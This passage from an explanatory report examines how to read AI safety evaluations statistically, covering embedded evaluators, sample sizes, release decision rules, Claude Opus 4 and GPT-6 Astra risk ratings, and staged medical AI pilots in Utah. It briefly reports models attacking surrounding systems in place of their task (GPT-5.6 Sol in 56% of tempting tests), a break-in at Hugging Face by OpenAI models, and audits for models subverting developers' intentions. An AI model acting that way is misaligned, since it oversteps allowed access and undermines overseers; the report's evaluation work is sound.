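METR had less control over its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

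### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opposes embedded evaluators having other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. It also calls for them to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and funding that doesn't stop if their findings are unflattering.

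OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these evaluators may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that this isn't the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Goodfire may also have a conflict of interest, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar it from doing the assessment.

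Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

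Even with this much access, sampling error remains. Suppose a company has a million transcripts of internal use, and the evaluators read 3,000 at random and find no attempts at subversion. By the rule of three, the full collection could still contain about 1,000 attempts. Automated searches can cover more transcripts, but someone must then measure how many attempts they miss.

Researchers have also proposed scales for reporting how deep a review went. One has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the developer. Another grades the access that evaluators receive, to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under the EU's Code.

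### Why developers set limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise, but it wants them to be secure and used only where appropriate. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook recommends that reports describe the tasks, the system and the testing budget as far as security and confidentiality allow. OpenAI also considers it impractical to build a custom harness for every combination of task and system, even though this would best show what each system can do.

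Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's long review. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the company's speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

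These are good reasons to withhold some things. SecureBio itself withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm. But a rival or an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of prompts in a test or from how often two raters disagreed. Developers and reviewers could publish these figures even if they have to keep the prompts secret.

### The figures to ask for

A reader who wants to judge a test result should look for these eight figures or facts:

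- Items: how many there were, where they came from, and how many were variants of one another.
- Trials: how many times the system ran on each item.
- Exclusions: how many runs the tester dropped or rescored, why, and what the result would be otherwise. SecureBio's knowledge scores for GPT-6.2 Astra leave out refused questions, for example. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the others right, it scores 60% by this method and 30% if refusals count as failures.
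- Raters: how many there were, their qualifications, who paid them, and how many outputs each one labelled. For an AI judge, the report should give its sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human labels behind each.
- Agreement: how often the raters agreed before they discussed anything, with separate counts for failures and acceptable outputs.
- Interval: the range around the result, how the tester calculated it, and whether it covers new items or only the ones in the test.
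- Stopping rule: how many items the tester planned to run, and whether anyone looked at the results before deciding to stop.
- Version tested: the exact model, settings, tools and safeguards, and whether they match the released system. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit had access to several versions of the model and reported results for the one described to it as the representative launch candidate.

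The clinic knows only that its original test had 300 items with one trial each, and that an AI judge gave the labels. It can calculate the interval itself, but it would have to ask the developer for the rest.

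## How should a small study count in the decision to release?

Even with all eight figures, the clinic would still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. That depends on how likely the assistant is to be over the limit and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Weighing the two costs

Let p be the probability that the assistant's failure rate is above 1%. C_harm is the cost of releasing an assistant that is over the limit, and C_delay is the cost of holding back one that is under it. Releasing has an expected cost of p × C_harm, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_delay. Releasing is therefore the cheaper choice when:

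p < C_delay / (C_delay + C_harm)

If harm is ten times as costly as delay, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

To calculate p, the clinic needs a prior belief about the failure rate, which it updates with the test results. A convenient family of priors is Beta(1, b), under which the chance that the rate is above 1% is 0.99ᵇ. Every clean test adds 1 to b. The flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). A more optimistic prior, Beta(1, 99), has an average failure rate of 1%. The chance that the assistant is over the limit is then:

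| Evidence | Flat prior | Beta(1, 99) prior |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 99% | 37% |
| 60 tests, all clean | 54% | 20% |
| 300 tests, all clean | 5% | 2% |
| 300 tests, 3 harmful answers | 64% | 43% |

Neither prior permits release after 60 clean tests, but both do after 300. The last row shows the clinic's original test, assuming that all 3 of the judge's flags are right and that the judge missed nothing. Neither prior permits release on that result.

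With the flat prior, the clinic needs 238 clean tests to get below 9%, or 399 tests if one of the answers is harmful. If harm is a hundred times as bad as delay, rather than ten, the clinic needs 459 clean tests, so two doctors who disagree by a factor of ten about how bad harm is would differ by only about 220 tests.

The developer loses sales during a delay, while patients suffer any harm from a release, so the clinic shouldn't let the developer decide how to weigh delay against harm. The clinic should also fix that ratio before it has the results.

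The rule is a simplification because it treats an assistant that fails 1.1% of the time as no better than one that fails 10% of the time. A fuller calculation would weight the harm from each possible failure rate by its probability. The rule also leaves out a third option, testing more. A clinic with 60 clean answers could collect another 178, which would often do less harm than either mistake.

### Prior evidence has to be earned

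In the formula, the Beta(1, 99) prior counts as 99 earlier clean tests, and the flat prior counts as one. An assessor who chooses the Beta(1, 99) prior without evidence in effect adds 98 clean tests that nobody ran. If harm and delay were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and an assessor using this prior could release the system before running any tests.

The clinic could justify such a prior with clean results from an earlier version of the assistant, if doctors labelled the answers and the prompts resembled real messages. The clinic should give these results less weight the more the assistant has changed since then. If it thinks they are half as informative as new results, 200 clean answers from the earlier version count as 100.

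Nolla Health, a company in Utah, faced the same question with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before its first patient. If the system had made no errors in those cases and each counted as much as a real patient, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.03%, and the first 100 patients would have added almost nothing. But Fadul also calls those 100 patients "really critically important", which makes sense only if a test case counts for much less than a real patient. If it counts for a hundredth as much, the 10,000 cases are equivalent to about 100 patients. A regulator would also need to know how many of the 10,000 cases the system got wrong.

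### Why caution needs less evidence than confidence

Suppose the clinic starts with the Beta(1, 99) prior, which gives a 37% chance that the assistant is over the limit, and tests only 20 prompts. If all 20 answers are clean, the chance falls to 30%. If one is harmful, it rises to 67%. One harmful answer changes the estimate much more than 20 clean ones because good and bad assistants both usually give clean answers.

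A serious failure matters whatever the sample size once a doctor has confirmed it, even though one case in 20 is a very poor estimate of how often the failure happens.

A null result from a small study is much weaker evidence. An assistant that fails 2% of the time, double the limit, has a 30% chance of completing 60 prompts without failing. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners found no significant benefit from AI, but couldn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

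A null result also covers only what the study tested. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that misuse studies have to pick a particular route to harm. AI that doesn't help people along that route might still help them along another. Similarly, 60 error-free answers about doses wouldn't show the clinic how well the system handles questions about chest pain.

### Small studies exaggerate the effects they find

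Small studies can also make an effect look too large. Suppose that patients choose the right level of care 60% of the time with a search engine and 65% of the time with the assistant, and the clinic tests this with 100 people in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, so a difference must be at least 13.4 points to be statistically significant. Any significant result must therefore be more than two and a half times the true 5-point effect.

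About 11% of such studies would find a significant difference. Those that did would estimate it at nearly 17 points on average, over three times the true difference, and about 3% of them would wrongly favour the search engine. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call an exaggerated estimate a Type M (magnitude) error and an estimate in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. They advise researchers to work out how likely these errors are by assuming a plausible effect size, based on evidence from outside the study.

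If the clinic published only its significant results, patients would hear an exaggerated claim that the assistant improves decisions by 17 points. A small misuse study that finds a significant danger will also tend to overstate it, so the developer might take precautions straight away but should repeat the study before relying on the size of the effect.

### Claude Opus 4 and a trial with 8 to 10 people per group

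In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. These are stricter safeguards against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One of the main pieces of evidence was a trial that Anthropic describes in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans:

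| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

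The trial's size supports that judgement. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio is 1.7 to 3.7. If they are 95% margins of error, the interval is 1.4 to 4.4. So the model clearly helped people write better plans, but the trial couldn't show that the ratio was below 2.8. With standard deviations of 13 points and the same averages, each group would have needed more than 80 people to bring the upper bound below 2.8.

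The trial could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous either. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, so the only possible verdicts were "acceptable" and "unclear".

Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. The model scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where more than 80% counted as a sign that it needed ASL-3. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 that would have caused concern, although Anthropic considered the human grading of those questions unreliable. In a test with 10 pathogens, it never designed DNA fragments that would both assemble properly and evade manufacturers' screening. After questioning the model for three days, Deloitte's biosecurity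 specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

Ho and Berg conclude that tests like these don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still consider the precautions largely justified, because the tests also couldn't show that the risk was low.

The precautions also had fairly minor drawbacks. In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said that the new filters target a narrow class of requests about weapons, need only moderate extra computing power, and may occasionally block legitimate questions. It could also remove the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. Even a small probability of serious danger justifies precautions with drawbacks this minor.

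### GPT-6 Astra and a rating based on two main targets

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, when it had only a few days of internal test results for a new model called Astra. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human help:

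- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Its wider response also followed the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

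On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts had set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had broken lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to break the official version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

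Two successes are enough to prove that Astra can break into well-protected software, but they say less about whether it can do so in "many" systems. Even if OpenAI had picked the two targets at random, two successes out of two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 22%. Irregular, an outside security company, tested more widely. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. (With only seven, it could still succeed on up to 35% of similar ones.)

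The evidence for "many" was therefore mixed, and the final rating depended partly on expert judgement. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher level, since wrongly choosing the lower one could have left dangerous abilities without enough protection.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with additional safeguards. At first, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

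OpenAI was also careful about the reassuring results. In one set of tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Is "cannot rule out" too strict?

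No finite test can reduce a risk to zero, so a company that requires certainty would never release anything. A rule with a definite limit can avoid this, but it may still hold back useful systems. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including computer defence. While defenders wait for access, flaws that Astra could have helped them find remain unfixed.

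Tests that become too easy create a further problem. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. A "cannot rule out" rule then applies to every new model, so it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for other companies and governments to act.

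One argument for such rules is that they give the developer a reason to run better tests. If safeguards were required only after someone had proved the danger, a developer could avoid them by testing very little. Both companies still released their models, with extra protections.

Anthropic called its protections provisional, but protections like these may be hard to remove. Removing them requires good evidence that a model is safe without them, and that evidence is difficult to produce in the zone of ambiguity.

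The decision rule helps here because its threshold depends on the loss each precaution would cause. Suppose a serious misuse would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a delay would cause a loss of 100, and a narrow filter would cause a loss of 1, and that either precaution would prevent the misuse. A delay is justified if the probability of misuse is above 100/1,100, or 9%, while the filter is justified above 1/1,001, or 0.1%. At a probability of 3%, the company should add the filter and release the model. "We cannot rule it out" could describe 3% or 30%, so a developer that uses the phrase should also give a rough probability and the loss the precaution would cause.

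By the same reasoning, the clinic has more choices than releasing the assistant or holding it back. It could let the assistant answer questions about opening hours and appointments by itself, and have a nurse approve any answer about medicines.

### Staged release as continued sampling

A developer can also keep collecting evidence after release, starting with a few users under close supervision. Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah began on 5 October 2026 and has three stages, which HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes:

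1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends out prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them weekly.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. (Becker's Hospital Review reported a weekly sample.)

If the physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the rate of bad prescriptions is just under 3%. After 500 clean cases it is 0.6%.

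Suppose Utah wanted the rate to be below 1%. With the flat prior, 100 clean cases would leave a 36% chance that the true rate was higher. That is far too high if harm is ten times as bad as delay. But in the second stage a physician would catch a bad prescription within about a week, and a week of the wrong acne cream does little damage. If harm is then no worse than delay, the threshold is 50% and the pilot can move to that stage. By the end of the second stage, 500 clean cases would reduce the chance to 0.7%, low enough even if harm in the third stage were a hundred times as bad as delay. So each stage only has to provide enough evidence for the risk of the next one.

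Checking only a sample makes problems slower to find. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are bad, a physician who checks 100 will miss all the bad ones more than a third of the time. Over three months, the chance of missing them every time falls to about 4%, but by then about 30 patients will have received a bad prescription.

Other Utah pilots allow some disagreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Passing the first stage with 4 disagreements would put an upper bound of about 3.6% on the true disagreement rate, and passing the second with 9 would put it at about 1.6%. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first stage 44% of the time, so the second stage provides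 most of the protection.

A study with many cases in total can also provide little evidence about each kind of case. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions for nearly 200 medications, could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per medication. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own.

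In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, despite its staged design. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Physician review answers the worry about patients in the first stage, but it doesn't show that this stage will provide enough evidence for the later ones.

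The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the physicians see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. If they do, they may agree too readily, as the crowd workers did with suggested labels. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. This comparison helps readers interpret the level of agreement. A 3% rate of disagreement with the AI would be worrying if physicians disagree with each other 1% of the time, but not if they disagree with each other 6% of the time.

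A staged release can also provide a control group with little extra effort. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway. If the clinic drew lots to decide which patients got the assistant first, it could compare their care with that of the patients still waiting.

### Harms that staging can't undo

Staged release works well for acne creams because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the Utah pilot excludes oral drugs, pregnant patients and isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The company must also report adverse events within 24 hours. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more reluctant to allow a pilot if a mistake could do serious or lasting damage.

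If a wrong answer can kill, even the first patient is at risk, and a doctor who reads the answers a week later can't prevent the harm. The clinic should therefore keep requiring a doctor to approve every answer about dangerous drugs before it is used, even after the assistant has done well on everything else.

Some harms are too rare to appear in the early stages. If the assistant gives a fatal answer once in 50,000 conversations, a stage with 500 patients who have one conversation each has about a 1% chance of revealing it. Other harms, such as a missed cancer that another doctor finds a year later, appear only after the stage has ended.

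Misuse is even harder to assess, because the first users are usually the ones the developer trusts most. A few vetted security researchers can show OpenAI whether Astra helps defenders, but their good behaviour is weak evidence about what criminals would do with the same access. OpenAI can withdraw access later, but anyone who had already built an attack would still have it. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so it needs evidence about irreversible harms before publishing them.
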